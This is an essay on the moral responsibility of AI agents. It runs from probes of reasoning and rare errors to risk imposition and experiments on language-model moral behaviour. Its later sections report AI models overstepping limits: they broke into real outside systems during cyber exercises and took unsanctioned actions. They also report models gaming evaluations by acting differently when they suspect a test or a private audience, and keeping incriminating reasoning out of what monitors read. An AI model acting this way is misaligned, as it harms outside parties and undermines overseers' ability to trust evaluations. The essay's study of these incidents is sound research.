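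This shows that a model can produce a fluent argument for a decision that something else is pushing it towards. It is weaker evidence that the model had decided in advance, because the researchers kept pushing while it wrote its reasoning, so the push could have affected each step. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push when it reasoned than when it answered directly, so the reasoning may have contributed to the effect.

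*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. Probes scored only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the text alone, and 0.976 at the end. The late score doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the decision, since the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written. But the low earlier scores give no sign that the model decided at the start.

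The difficulty of the task may explain some of this disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes with a monitor that read only the written reasoning. It also cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately. On easier questions, the models often had their final answer long before their reasoning revealed it. This happened less on harder questions.

A 48-euro taxi receipt is an easy case, so an expense agent may well settle on the honest figure before it writes anything. That needn't count against the agent, just as we don't fault a person for writing the letter A without deliberating about how. A trip that was partly a holiday would better test whether the agent's reasoning affects the figure it reports.

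Early decisions also can't explain why an agent occasionally departs from its usual action on the same claim. Before a model writes its first word, its internal activity depends only on the text it has received. If an engineer submits the same receipts 1,000 times, that activity will be practically identical each time, so no probe could pick out the one run that will end in an inflated claim. The model may already have a strong tendency to file honestly, but that run differs from the other 999 because of the tokens the model samples later, either in its reasoning or in the final step.

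### Changing the reasoning to test it

None of these experiments involved moral choices, but researchers could adapt their methods by editing an agent's reasoning to see whether its action changes. Young describes an earlier study in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the models' answers varied widely from task to task.

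Suppose an engineer deletes the sentence in which the expense agent notes that an inflated claim would take money from sick colleagues, and stops the agent from writing it again. If the rate of inflated claims rises from 0.1% to 20%, the sentence was helping to keep the agent honest. Its honest filings would then be deliberate in something like Aristotle's sense, at least if the agent has desires that its deliberation can shape. This would be true even though the agent sampled the sentence at random, because people don't choose which considerations occur to them either.

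If the rate stays at 0.1%, the sentence wasn't needed. The agent might be copying the figure from the receipt, or it might be honest from habit, like the clerk who hands back the change. The engineer could find out which by changing what honesty requires, as with the random agent.

To accuse the agent of deliberate fraud, the engineer would need more specific evidence. The engineer would have to find reasoning in which the agent recognised that it would be cheating the fund and decided to do so, and show that it would probably have filed an honest claim without that reasoning.

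## Rare wrong actions and the ability to do wrong

If the engineer finds no such reasoning, the inflated claim looks more like a mistake than a fraud. People also make rare mistakes even when they are trying their hardest, and theories of responsibility have trouble with this. Sripada set out the problem in *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019), seven years before his talk on reinforcement learning.

### Fei's four errors

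Fei is taking part in a psychology experiment. Words appear on a screen, and she has to name the colour of the letters, which is hard when red letters spell the word "green". She is deeply committed to doing her best, and she gets 996 out of 1,000 trials right.

On the reasons-responsiveness view, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. Fei's mechanism does this extremely well. On every trial she has a reason to name the colour she sees, and if the colour had been different, she would almost certainly have answered differently. So the view seems to make her responsible for all 1,000 answers, including the four wrong ones. Sripada finds this hard to accept, because Fei is powerless to prevent rare errors. If each error cost a charity 100 euros, few people would blame her for the 400 euros lost.

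Fei is "powerless" only in the sense that she can't make a perfect run likely, because she is already trying as hard as she can. A perfect run is still possible, since if every trial carries an independent 0.4% chance of error, she has a 1.8% chance of getting all 1,000 right. Over 10,000 trials, the chance falls to about four in a billion billion.

The case resembles the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing that it will lose. But someone who believes this of every ticket and combines her beliefs has to conclude that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will. Many philosophers solve this by saying that a person can be justified in holding each belief separately without being justified in believing that all of them are true.

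Fei likewise seems able to get each trial right but unable to get them all right. The usual solution to the lottery paradox doesn't help here, though, because no step of Sripada's argument adds the trials together. A reasons-responsive mechanism produced her error on, say, trial 212, so the theory implies that she is responsible for that error. The same reasoning applies separately to the other three errors and doesn't require the claim that she is responsible for the total.

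A defender of the theory could answer that Fei's powerlessness concerns the whole series, so it doesn't follow that she was unable to get trial 212 right. After all, she got hundreds of similar trials right. This is correct, but it doesn't make the verdict on trial 212 seem fairer, because she was doing her best on that trial too.

Another reply is that the errors come from a different mechanism. Perhaps Fei's attention lapsed four times, and a lapse of attention doesn't respond to reasons. Sripada answers that the same imperfect mechanism produces both the right and wrong answers. This fits a common psychological model of such tasks, in which the brain gathers noisy evidence for each answer until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Occasionally, noise pushes the evidence for the wrong answer to the threshold first, although nothing has broken down. It is also too easy to assign an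 awkward case to a new mechanism, as with Mele's agoraphobic man. The same reasoning would excuse any clerk who gave in to temptation.

Fischer and Ravizza can give a better reply by separating responsibility from blame. Fei could be responsible for her errors, in the sense that she is open to moral assessment for them, without deserving blame, because she tried her best. This verdict is less harsh, but it makes blame depend on how hard she tried and what she cared about, which is roughly the quality-of-will view.

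An expense agent that aims at accuracy and occasionally samples a wrong figure is a lot like Fei. The reply about different mechanisms is even weaker for the agent, since the same parameters and sampling code produce all 1,000 claims. The reply is more plausible if an odd word in the agent's notes leads to an unusual line of reasoning, which could perhaps count as a separate mechanism.

The idea of effort is harder to apply to an AI. People excuse Fei's four errors because she was concentrating, and would be less forgiving if she had been watching television. An operator can give the expense agent more time to reason or have it read every form twice, but then the operator decides how hard it tries.

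### Slips, weakness of will and the policy

The psychologist William James described absent-minded people who go upstairs to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed. They get into bed intentionally, since nobody forces them to, but they went upstairs to dress. Their action is a slip, and so are Fei's wrong answers. A slip is an intentional action that doesn't match what the agent was trying to do.

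Weakness of will is different because the person knows what he is doing. On the traditional account, a weak-willed person judges that one action is better and freely does another. For example, a clerk might add 20 euros to a fare claim even though he thinks he ought to claim the true fare. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too easily. On his account, a clerk who resolves never to pad a claim and later talks himself out of it is weak-willed, even if he now believes that padding is fine.

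The expense agent may also have been following its policy exactly when it inflated the claim. If the policy gives inflating a probability of 0.1%, an occasional inflated claim is consistent with it. A footballer might similarly decide to shoot 60% of his penalties to the left and 40% to the right, so that goalkeepers can't predict his shots. When he shoots right, he is following his plan, not slipping or being weak-willed.

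But the footballer chose his percentages because they help him score. The expense agent's policy only describes how likely it is to do various things, and the agent doesn't consult the 0.1% figure when it files a claim. If it is trying to report the true fare, an inflated claim can be consistent with its policy and still be a slip. An agent that had decided to cheat occasionally, because occasional cheating is hard to detect, would be more like the footballer.

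An engineer could look for evidence that distinguishes these explanations.

| Test | A slip | Weakness of will | A plan to cheat occasionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes written before the claim | They aim at the true figure | They call the true figure right, then depart from it | They describe the plan or treat cheating as acceptable |
| Return the form for checking | The agent usually corrects it | The agent may correct it or make an excuse | The agent keeps the figure or hides the error |
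| Raise the gain from 20 to 200 euros | The rate stays about the same | The rate probably rises | The rate changes if the plan weighs gain against risk |

The agent's later steps also help show whether it slipped. If it enters 480 euros on the form and then writes to the employee that she will receive 48, it has almost certainly slipped. If it alters the mileage to match a 480-euro fare, a slip is less likely, though still possible. A language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so it might justify a figure it first entered by accident. In the experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, models produced arguments for decisions that the researchers had pushed them into.

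These tests require a lot of data when wrong actions are rare. The engineer would need about 23,500 runs under each condition to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% by ordinary statistical standards. She would learn more from each run by starting the agent partway through an inflated claim, with its earlier notes restored, and seeing whether it corrects the figure.

Which explanation is right affects what people can reasonably say to the agent. It makes sense to tell an agent that slipped to check its figures, but an agent that planned to cheat may already have checked them. On Holton's account, a weak-willed agent had a resolution that it should have kept. That resolution has to last from one claim to the next, for instance in the agent's notes. An agent that starts every claim with no memory of the others can act against its judgement, but it can't give up a resolution that it made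 last week.

### Whether a norm binds only those who can break it

If the policy were the only standard, the agent could never do wrong, because every available action with a probability above zero would comply with it. By that standard, the inflated claim would not be a mistake, since the policy allowed it. Many philosophers think that a standard nobody can violate isn't a norm. They accept some version of the error condition, which says that a norm binds an agent only if the agent can break it.

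Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who defends a Kantian theory of action, uses this idea against a simple view of practical reason. Most people accept that someone with a goal should take the necessary means to it. But if a person's goals are just whatever she pursues, she can never fail to pursue them, so the principle gives her no guidance. The same objection applies to anyone who infers the expense agent's goal entirely from its filings, because if the agent inflates one claim in a thousand, they will conclude that it wanted to inflate one in a thousand.

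Lavin (2004) points out in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* that the error condition can mean two things. The weaker reading requires only that some action would count as breaking the norm, while the stronger requires that the agent be able to perform such an action. When a shield removes every inflated claim from the expense agent's options, the norm of honesty still meets the weaker condition, because an inflated claim would still be dishonest, but it fails the stronger one, because the agent can't submit such a claim.

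The stronger version is hard to combine with constitutivism, the view that some principles bind people because following them is part of what it is to act. According to Fix, Lavin accepts that the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow such principles. But on the stronger version, that capacity would also be partly a capacity to violate them, and Lavin argues that constitutivism can't allow this.

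One possible response is to treat errors as failures of a capacity rather than part of its purpose. Someone who speaks French can make mistakes in French, which a stone can't do, but she didn't have to learn to make them. Similarly, a moral agent may be able to do wrong only because its ability to do right is imperfect. If so, an agent that lost the ability to do wrong by becoming better at doing right would not have lost anything valuable.

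*Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, defends a condition of this kind on other grounds. It appeals to what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, and rejects arguments based on the nature of rules and on the moral importance of having alternatives. Reactive attitudes do seem out of place when failure is impossible. An employee may be grateful to a clerk who corrects a mistake to her benefit, but she isn't usually grateful to an online form for rejecting a wrong total.

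This consideration gives some support to the idea that beings who hold one another to moral standards must be fallible, but less to the idea that each of them must be able to break every standard. Most people could never bring themselves to poison a child for money, but nobody concludes that the norm against it applies only to the few who could.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a holy will, such as God's, which necessarily wills what is right. The moral law is valid for a holy will, but Kant says that "ought" has no place there, because such a will already wills what the law requires. Human beings have inclinations that can pull them away from the law, so they experience it as a command. On Kant's view, then, a being that can't do wrong has no obligations but can still be good.

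A holy will does right because it is perfectly rational, and neither a shield nor a temperature setting can guarantee that rationality. Having no chance of inflating a claim wouldn't be enough to give the expense agent a holy will, since a pocket calculator also never overstates a total. An agent with a wrong-action rate of 0.1% is more like a human being in one respect, because it can fail to do what it should, but people don't admire each other for being able to fail.

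### Good people who could not do otherwise

In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Susan Wolf imagines two swimmers on different beaches who each see a child struggling in the water, understand that the child needs help, and immediately swim out. One could have stayed on the beach, but the other couldn't have, because her understanding of the situation and her concern for the child were too strong. Wolf sees no reason to give the second swimmer less credit, since she did the right thing for the right reasons and being able to ignore those reasons would not have improved her.

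On Wolf's account, however, it is unfair to blame someone who stays on the beach because a psychological condition makes her unable to see or respond to the child's need. Responsibility for either right or wrong actions therefore requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, but responsibility for doing right doesn't require the ability to do wrong.

An expense agent that always filed honestly because it recognised who would lose the money would therefore earn at least as much credit as one that did so 999 times out of 1,000. The implications of Wolf's account for the one inflated claim are less clear. If the agent can act on the moral reason, it presumably could on that occasion too, and so seems responsible for the claim. This brings back the problem about Fei, who could recognise and name the right colour on all 1,000 trials. Wolf's asymmetry explains why credit doesn't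 require the ability to do wrong, but leaves open how to judge a capable agent's rare mistakes.

Martin Luther is the standard example of someone who claims that he couldn't do otherwise. According to tradition, he refused to withdraw his writings in 1521 with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett argues that Luther was taking full responsibility for a decision that his conscience made unavoidable, and that people don't praise him less because it was unavoidable. Dennett adds that he hopes nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. He would be responsible for refusing, even if there were no real chance that he would accept.

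List thinks Luther could have recanted but was firmly resolved not to, so he doesn't take Luther's words literally. People explain what Luther did by saying that he had a choice between recanting and standing by his views, and that he rejected recanting. Nobody would admire him for not recanting if a sudden paralysis had stopped him from speaking.

Dennett can agree about the paralysis. He and List disagree about whether responsibility requires alternatives, but both give Luther credit because his refusal came from his own convictions. We can use the same test to distinguish between two expense agents that never inflate a claim. One always files the true fare because of its convictions, or something that works like them. The other tries to inflate claims and is always blocked.

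Bernard Williams gave a more detailed account of this kind of inability in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). When a person considers an action and says "I can't do that", she may mean that she would fail if she tried, as with lifting a car, or that the action disgusts or frightens her too much. But sometimes she means that she has concluded she is not prepared to do it, and this conclusion expresses what she cares about. Williams calls this a moral incapacity. If she later does it knowingly, she was wrong about what she could do.

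A moral incapacity is an inability to do something knowingly. Someone who is incapable of knowingly betraying a friend might still betray him by accident, by mentioning his address to a stranger who is looking for him. Similarly, an expense agent might be incapable of knowingly taking money from sick colleagues and still enter a wrong figure once in a thousand claims. Another agent might inflate only one claim in a million, but if it knows that it is cheating the fund, it doesn't have the incapacity. So a rate of wrong actions above zero doesn't rule out moral incapacity, and a lower rate doesn't always mean that an agent is closer to having one.

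A claim that an AI system has such an incapacity would need a good deal of support. The system would have to be able to consider the action as an option and reject it because of what it cares about. A model that has never learned to fill in a false receipt merely lacks a skill. A model that stops whenever the word "fraud" appears might be more like someone with a phobia, especially if it also refuses to help an auditor investigate fraud.

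### From one in a thousand to zero

A company could reduce the expense agent's wrong-action rate from 0.1% to zero by adding a shield. It could also do so by training the agent until its own reasons always led to an honest claim, then having it take the top-scored action every time. The accounts discussed so far differ on how either change would affect the agent's moral position.

| Account | A shield makes the rate zero | The agent's own reasons make the rate zero |
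|---|---|---|
| Good conduct is enough | The agent acts better | The agent acts better, by the same amount |
| List | The agent no longer chooses the honest figure | The agent still chooses it |
| Fischer and Ravizza | It depends whether the shield or the agent's reasons produced the honest claims | The agent is still reasons-responsive |
| Strong error condition | Honesty is no longer a norm for the agent | Honesty is no longer a norm for the agent |
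| Wolf | The agent gets credit only if it acted for the right reasons | The agent gets full credit |
| Williams | The agent has met an obstacle | The agent may have a moral incapacity |

Of these, only the strong error condition implies a moral loss in both cases. It is also the hardest to believe in the second case, since it implies that the agent would stop being bound by honesty as soon as it became perfectly honest.

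It also makes whether an agent is subject to a moral norm depend too much on tiny probabilities. An agent that handles 300,000 claims a year and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of inflating each one will inflate a claim about every 3.3 million years on average. But a random-number generator with 32-bit output can produce only about 4.3 billion different numbers. Depending on which numbers the software assigns to inflating a claim, the agent's real chance may be one in 4.3 billion or exactly zero. An engineer could turn a zero chance into a positive one by using longer random numbers, and it would be strange if that made the agent subject to a moral norm.

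List's formula for what is possible has a similar problem, but he can appeal instead to the best explanation of what the agent does. That explanation is the same whichever generator the company uses.

The difference between 0.1% and zero matters much more to the people whose money the agent handles. None of these accounts gives a company a good reason to leave some chance of fraud in the policy so that the agent can count as a moral agent, and the company should remove that chance if it can do so easily.

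### Who answers for a rate known in advance

Fei can't lower her error rate, but a company that deploys an expense agent usually has some control over the agent's. Suppose the company has found in testing that the agent overstates 0.1% of claims, by 20 euros each. If it uses the agent for 300,000 claims, it can expect about 300 overstatements and a loss of 6,000 euros, some of it from the hardship fund. The company knows roughly how many overstatements there will be and has decided to accept them, although it doesn't intend any of them or know which claims will be affected.

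This means the company is imposing a risk, which isn't always wrong. It also imposes one when it hires a clerk, since clerks make mistakes. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for negligence, under which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a second check costs 2,000 euros and catches 95% of the overstatements, it prevents an expected loss of 5,700 euros, so the company ought to pay for it. If the check costs 50,000 euros, the company can skip it under Hand's test. But the sick colleagues could still object, because the company saves the 50,000 euros while they bear part of the loss.

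It also matters whose attitude to risk the agent should follow. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) discusses artificial agents that aren't morally responsible for the decisions they make for people. She treats them as moral proxies, or extensions of those people's agency, and calls the question of who those people are the moral proxy problem. They might be low-level agents, such as individual users or the people who used to make each decision, or high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can influence many decisions at once.

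In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling by the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill this person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that will kill two people in another car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if it stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people. They would be risk-averse, which means accepting a worse result on average to avoid the worst outcomes. She doesn't think this is necessarily irrational or immoral.

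The same choice looks different to a designer whose cars will face it 100,000 times. The cars will kill about 300 people if they always stay in their lane and about 200 if they always change lanes. Changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250, so it is almost certain to save lives overall. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, meaning that it should choose the option with the best expected result each time.

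Thoma finds the same pattern in a rescue example. A coordination centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. A person facing this choice once might reasonably prefer to save one for certain. If a designer has to settle 100 such choices the same way, the riskier option saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is under 0.5%.

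Thoma points out that developers usually aim to build artificial agents that maximise the expected value of their objective, which makes the agents risk-neutral about whatever the objective measures. Developers have in effect answered the moral proxy problem in the designer's favour, often without discussing it.

A company choosing between two expense agents could face this conflict over money.

| | Agent with small errors | Agent with large errors |
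|---|---|---|
| Chance of overstating a claim | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of each overstatement | 20 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Expected loss per claim | 2 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Expected loss over 100 million claims | 2 million euros | 1.5 million euros |

A developer whose customers file 100 million claims is practically certain to do less damage with the agent that makes large errors. That agent is also a hundred times less likely to do wrong on any given claim. But the manager of a small hardship fund who understands these numbers might still sensibly prefer the other agent, because she can absorb an occasional loss of 20 euros, whereas a loss of 1,500 could leave her unable to help anyone that month.

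The developer could let each manager choose. Some writers on self-driving cars propose ethics settings that users can adjust, because they think imposing one set of values on everyone would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that this assumes the decision belongs to the user. She still thinks there is a good case for leaving people some choice when they reasonably disagree about risk. If a designer has to choose for users without knowing what they would want, one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. But many cautious choices together can be almost certain to produce worse results, including more deaths in the driving case.

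Choosing for everyone at once has drawbacks too. It gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of the results will differ from what those individuals would have chosen even after careful thought. Thoma adds that users are often closer to the harm. They decide to use the system, they may see what happens, and they have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice they didn't control and wouldn't have made is a considerable burden.

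These conflicts are a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. Thoma argues that it may be unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or to hold designers responsible for the total harm caused by choices that suited individual users. This is a good objection to holding everyone responsible for the same decision, but the people involved often make different ones. A developer decides how low to push the error rate and whether to disclose it, the company decides whether that rate is acceptable for its hardship fund, and the fund's manager may decide which claims to check. If the developer tells the company that the rate is one in a million when it is one in a thousand, most of the company's share of the blame moves to the developer.

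Luck makes it harder to assign responsibility by results. Thoma cites Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin's argument that whether a particular self-driving car ever has to cause harm is partly luck, so it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky users responsible. They propose that all users of such cars share the responsibility. Similarly, two departments that each put 1,000 claims through the same expense agent would each have about a 63% chance of at least one inflated claim. If only one department has an inflated claim, the other has no reason to think it was more careful, because both accepted the same risk.

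Every department could pay into a common fund that compensates whoever loses money. With a wrong-action rate of 0.1% and an average loss of 20 euros, the common fund would need about 2 cents per claim. These payments would repay the hardship fund, but someone would still have to find the inflated claims, tell the people affected, and decide whether 0.1% was an acceptable rate.

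## What experiments on language models show

The way inflated filings are spread across claims can also help identify their cause. Suppose an engineer submits 1,000 different expense claims 1,000 times each, and the agent inflates 1,000 of the million filings. If noise affects every claim equally, about 368 claims will have no inflated filings, about 368 will have one, and probably none will have more than seven. If a trigger causes the inflation, such as a particular combination of receipts, a single claim could account for all 1,000 inflated filings.

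Wrong actions also cluster in an agent that responds to moral reasons, as they did in the graded agent. To tell such an agent from one with a trigger, the engineer therefore has to change one fact at a time.

| What the engineer changes | If the cause is noise | If the cause is a trigger | If the agent responds to moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would lose the money | Same rate | Same rate, unless the change adds or removes the trigger | The rate changes |
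| Wording, or the order of the options | Same rate | The rate may jump | Same rate |
| Only the random draw | Occasional inflated filings | Nearly the same result every time | Occasional inflated filings, fewer where more is at stake |

Real models can combine all three patterns. Researchers have mostly tested models by asking them what someone should do in a described situation. This is easier than observing how a model acts, but its answers may not match its actions.

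### Sampled answers to moral questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 language models on 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better and 680 in which neither was clearly better. In one clear scenario, a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him, and in one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. The design still works, although the models are now very old.

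The researchers put each scenario to each model in six forms, using three phrasings and both orders of the two actions. They sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1, so each model gave 30 or 60 answers per scenario. They then grouped answers that meant the same thing and treated each action's share as an estimate of the probability that the model would choose it.

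Most models strongly favoured the common-sense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. An agent that responds to moral reasons would do this, but so would one that reproduces what people usually write about such cases.

Asking a question in different forms also distinguishes a model that answers at random from one that always chooses whichever action comes first, although both score 50% when researchers average over the two orders. Scherrer and colleagues found behavior resembling each among the smallest models. OpenAI's smallest models gave confident answers that changed with the order or phrasing, as if responding to a trigger. Those from Google and the research group BigScience were consistently uncertain across all the forms, which is more like noise.

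Wrong answers to the clear scenarios also clustered by subject. In some scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models chose the worse action with a probability of 75% or more. Many of these scenarios involved sports or games, where models chose to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves cards from the bottom of the deck, or take a shortcut in a marathon. Random errors wouldn't be concentrated in games, so the models may have treated cheating at games as less serious than other cheating, or may just have learned that players often cheat.

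Some of the uncertainty in the results may come from refusals. When a model gave no valid answer to one phrasing of a scenario, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a probability of 50%, the same as for a model that chose each option equally often.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused these scenarios and found that models' answers were much less consistent across question types in the ambiguous cases. Wording could affect models just as strongly in easy cases without visibly changing their answers, so steady answers there don't show that models are responding only to reasons. Suppose a change of phrasing raises one action's score by 1 relative to the other's. Under the softmax at a temperature of 1, the other action's probability falls from 50% to 27% if the choice was evenly balanced, but only from 0.27% to 0.1% if that action was already very unlikely.

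### Leaning towards inaction and "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In their first study, several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing. They showed this tendency, which psychologists call omission bias, more strongly than the people did.

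A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action "no" endorsed, a bias that people didn't share.

Suppose a clerk discovers that her manager has padded a claim. Researchers could ask a model "Should she report him?" or "Should she keep quiet?", and answering "no" to one amounts to answering "yes" to the other. If the model favoured reporting 40% of the time with the first wording and 70% with the second, the 30-point gap would come from the wording alone. Researchers have to ask both questions because a model that answers "no" to "Should she report him?" could prefer inaction or just prefer the word "no".

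According to PsyPost, people's answers were relatively stable across equivalent versions of the dilemmas. PsyPost also describes a third study that used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, while the people showed neither.

The preference for "no" is good evidence that these models did not respond only to moral reasons, since the wording of a question has no moral importance. The preference for inaction is harder to interpret. Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, so a model that prefers inaction may be giving a real moral consideration more weight than most people do. This defence is plausible when acting would kill someone, but weak when the question is whether to help a roommate.

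### Changing a fact that matters morally

To test whether a model acts on moral reasons, researchers also need to change what is at stake and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in 2026 while investigating four incidents in which Claude models, during cybersecurity exercises, gained access to outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake meant that they did. For three incidents, researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the saved record, changed something, and repeatedly sampled what it did next.

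The most morally important fact was whether the systems belonged to real people. At one point in the record of Claude Mythos 5, the researchers added evidence that the systems did. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside the limits of the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence.

Telling the model outright, in one added line, that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model stopped using its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

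The model responded to its target being real, but only when there was no room for doubt. Waiting for certainty is a poor way to respond to a risk of harming people. A hunter who thinks the movement in a bush may be a person should lower his rifle before he is certain. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour reckless, which seems right.

The researchers also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were within bounds. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since. The reminder was still just as true and binding, so the drop shows that the number of steps since the reminder, which has no moral importance, had a large effect on whether the model obeyed, although people get carried away too.

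Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added them.

An unreleased research model seemed to behave best in its original run, but this was partly luck. It wrongly concluded that it was working on a copy of the internet, and stopped immediately when it later realised that the systems were real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original run alone would have made it look much more reliable than it was. Fischer and Ravizza would still count a single such reaction as evidence that the model could respond to the reason for stopping, provided that this reason explains why it stopped.

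These experiments have two weaknesses. The restarted models had already been misbehaving for some time, so some of their later behavior may have been a continuation of that. Also, other language models classified most of the results.

### The facsimile problem

A model could pass all these tests and still be imitating people who understand morality. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and Manzin, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem. It is especially serious for language models because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many moral dilemmas and their usual answers. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a news report on the paper, explains the paper's distinction between giving answers that seem ethical (moral performance) and understanding why an action is right or wrong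 (moral competence).

Haas and colleagues identify two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations whose importance varies with context. People around the world also disagree about moral questions, so a model that serves all of them can't simply reproduce one group's answers.

One recommendation is to combine adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test looks for cases in which an AI that only imitates moral understanding would go wrong. For an agent that checks expense claims, one such case might be a claim that looks dishonest but isn't. Staff buy a leaving present for a colleague and, with the finance manager's agreement, list it as "stationery" because the colleague will see the form. An agent that has only learned to object to false descriptions will object to this one, whereas an agent that understands what is wrong with deceiving an employer should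 notice that the employer knows the truth. Another case might be a claim that looks honest but isn't, such as one with a genuine receipt that the employee has already sent to her insurer.

Confirmatory tests are meant to provide evidence that the right considerations produce the model's answers. An engineer could write pairs of claims that differ in one morally relevant fact and need opposite decisions. An agent that misses the fact will decide both claims the same way and get one wrong. An agent that guesses will get both right in about a quarter of the pairs, so 20 correct pairs out of 20 would be hard to explain by guessing.

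Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that models need when they advise people or act on their behalf.

Someone who thinks good conduct is enough can still care about moral competence, because it helps predict conduct in new situations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. No hospital could test every combination of patients in advance, so it would want some reason to expect good decisions about the untested ones. The university quotes the paper as saying that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

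These tests can make imitation a less likely explanation, but they can't exclude it. Once researchers publish an adversarial test, later models may learn from it, so passing it becomes weak evidence against imitation. The tests also can't settle the dispute between Véliz and Semler, because a robot that understood morality without feeling anything would give the same answers as a moral zombie that only behaved as if it understood, whatever facts the engineer changed. And they don't show whether a model could question the goals that training gave it, unless researchers design them to give it a reason to.

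### Models that suspect a test

The results also depend on what a model thinks is happening. If it suspects a test, it may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The rate that evaluators measure is an average:

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a is its wrong-action rate in those runs, and b is its wrong-action rate in the other runs.

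Suppose an expense agent inflates 0.01% of claims when it suspects a test and 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.2%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real claims, it will inflate about 0.95% of them, more than four times the measured rate. More test runs would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.95%.

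Anthropic rebuilt the situation from the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tried it on two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This doesn't show that they would be willing to harm a real person, so counting these runs as wrong actions may overstate how often they would knowingly do so.

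A model's belief that it is in a simulation is less of an excuse if the model was too willing to believe it. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It may have concluded that it was in a simulation because that allowed it to carry on.

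Some direct evidence also suggests that the expected audience matters. When asked partway through the task whether it might be causing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the researchers said that its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and the effect was on what the model said rather than what it did.

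OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of the company's most capable public model, says that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI looks for runs in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it. But this only catches suspicions that the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. So evaluators can't rely on written reasoning alone to tell whether a model suspects it is being graded or monitored.

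### Published rates of unsanctioned actions

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several organisations published figures on how often AI agents went beyond what their operators had allowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its figures after discovering an incident in its own research. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

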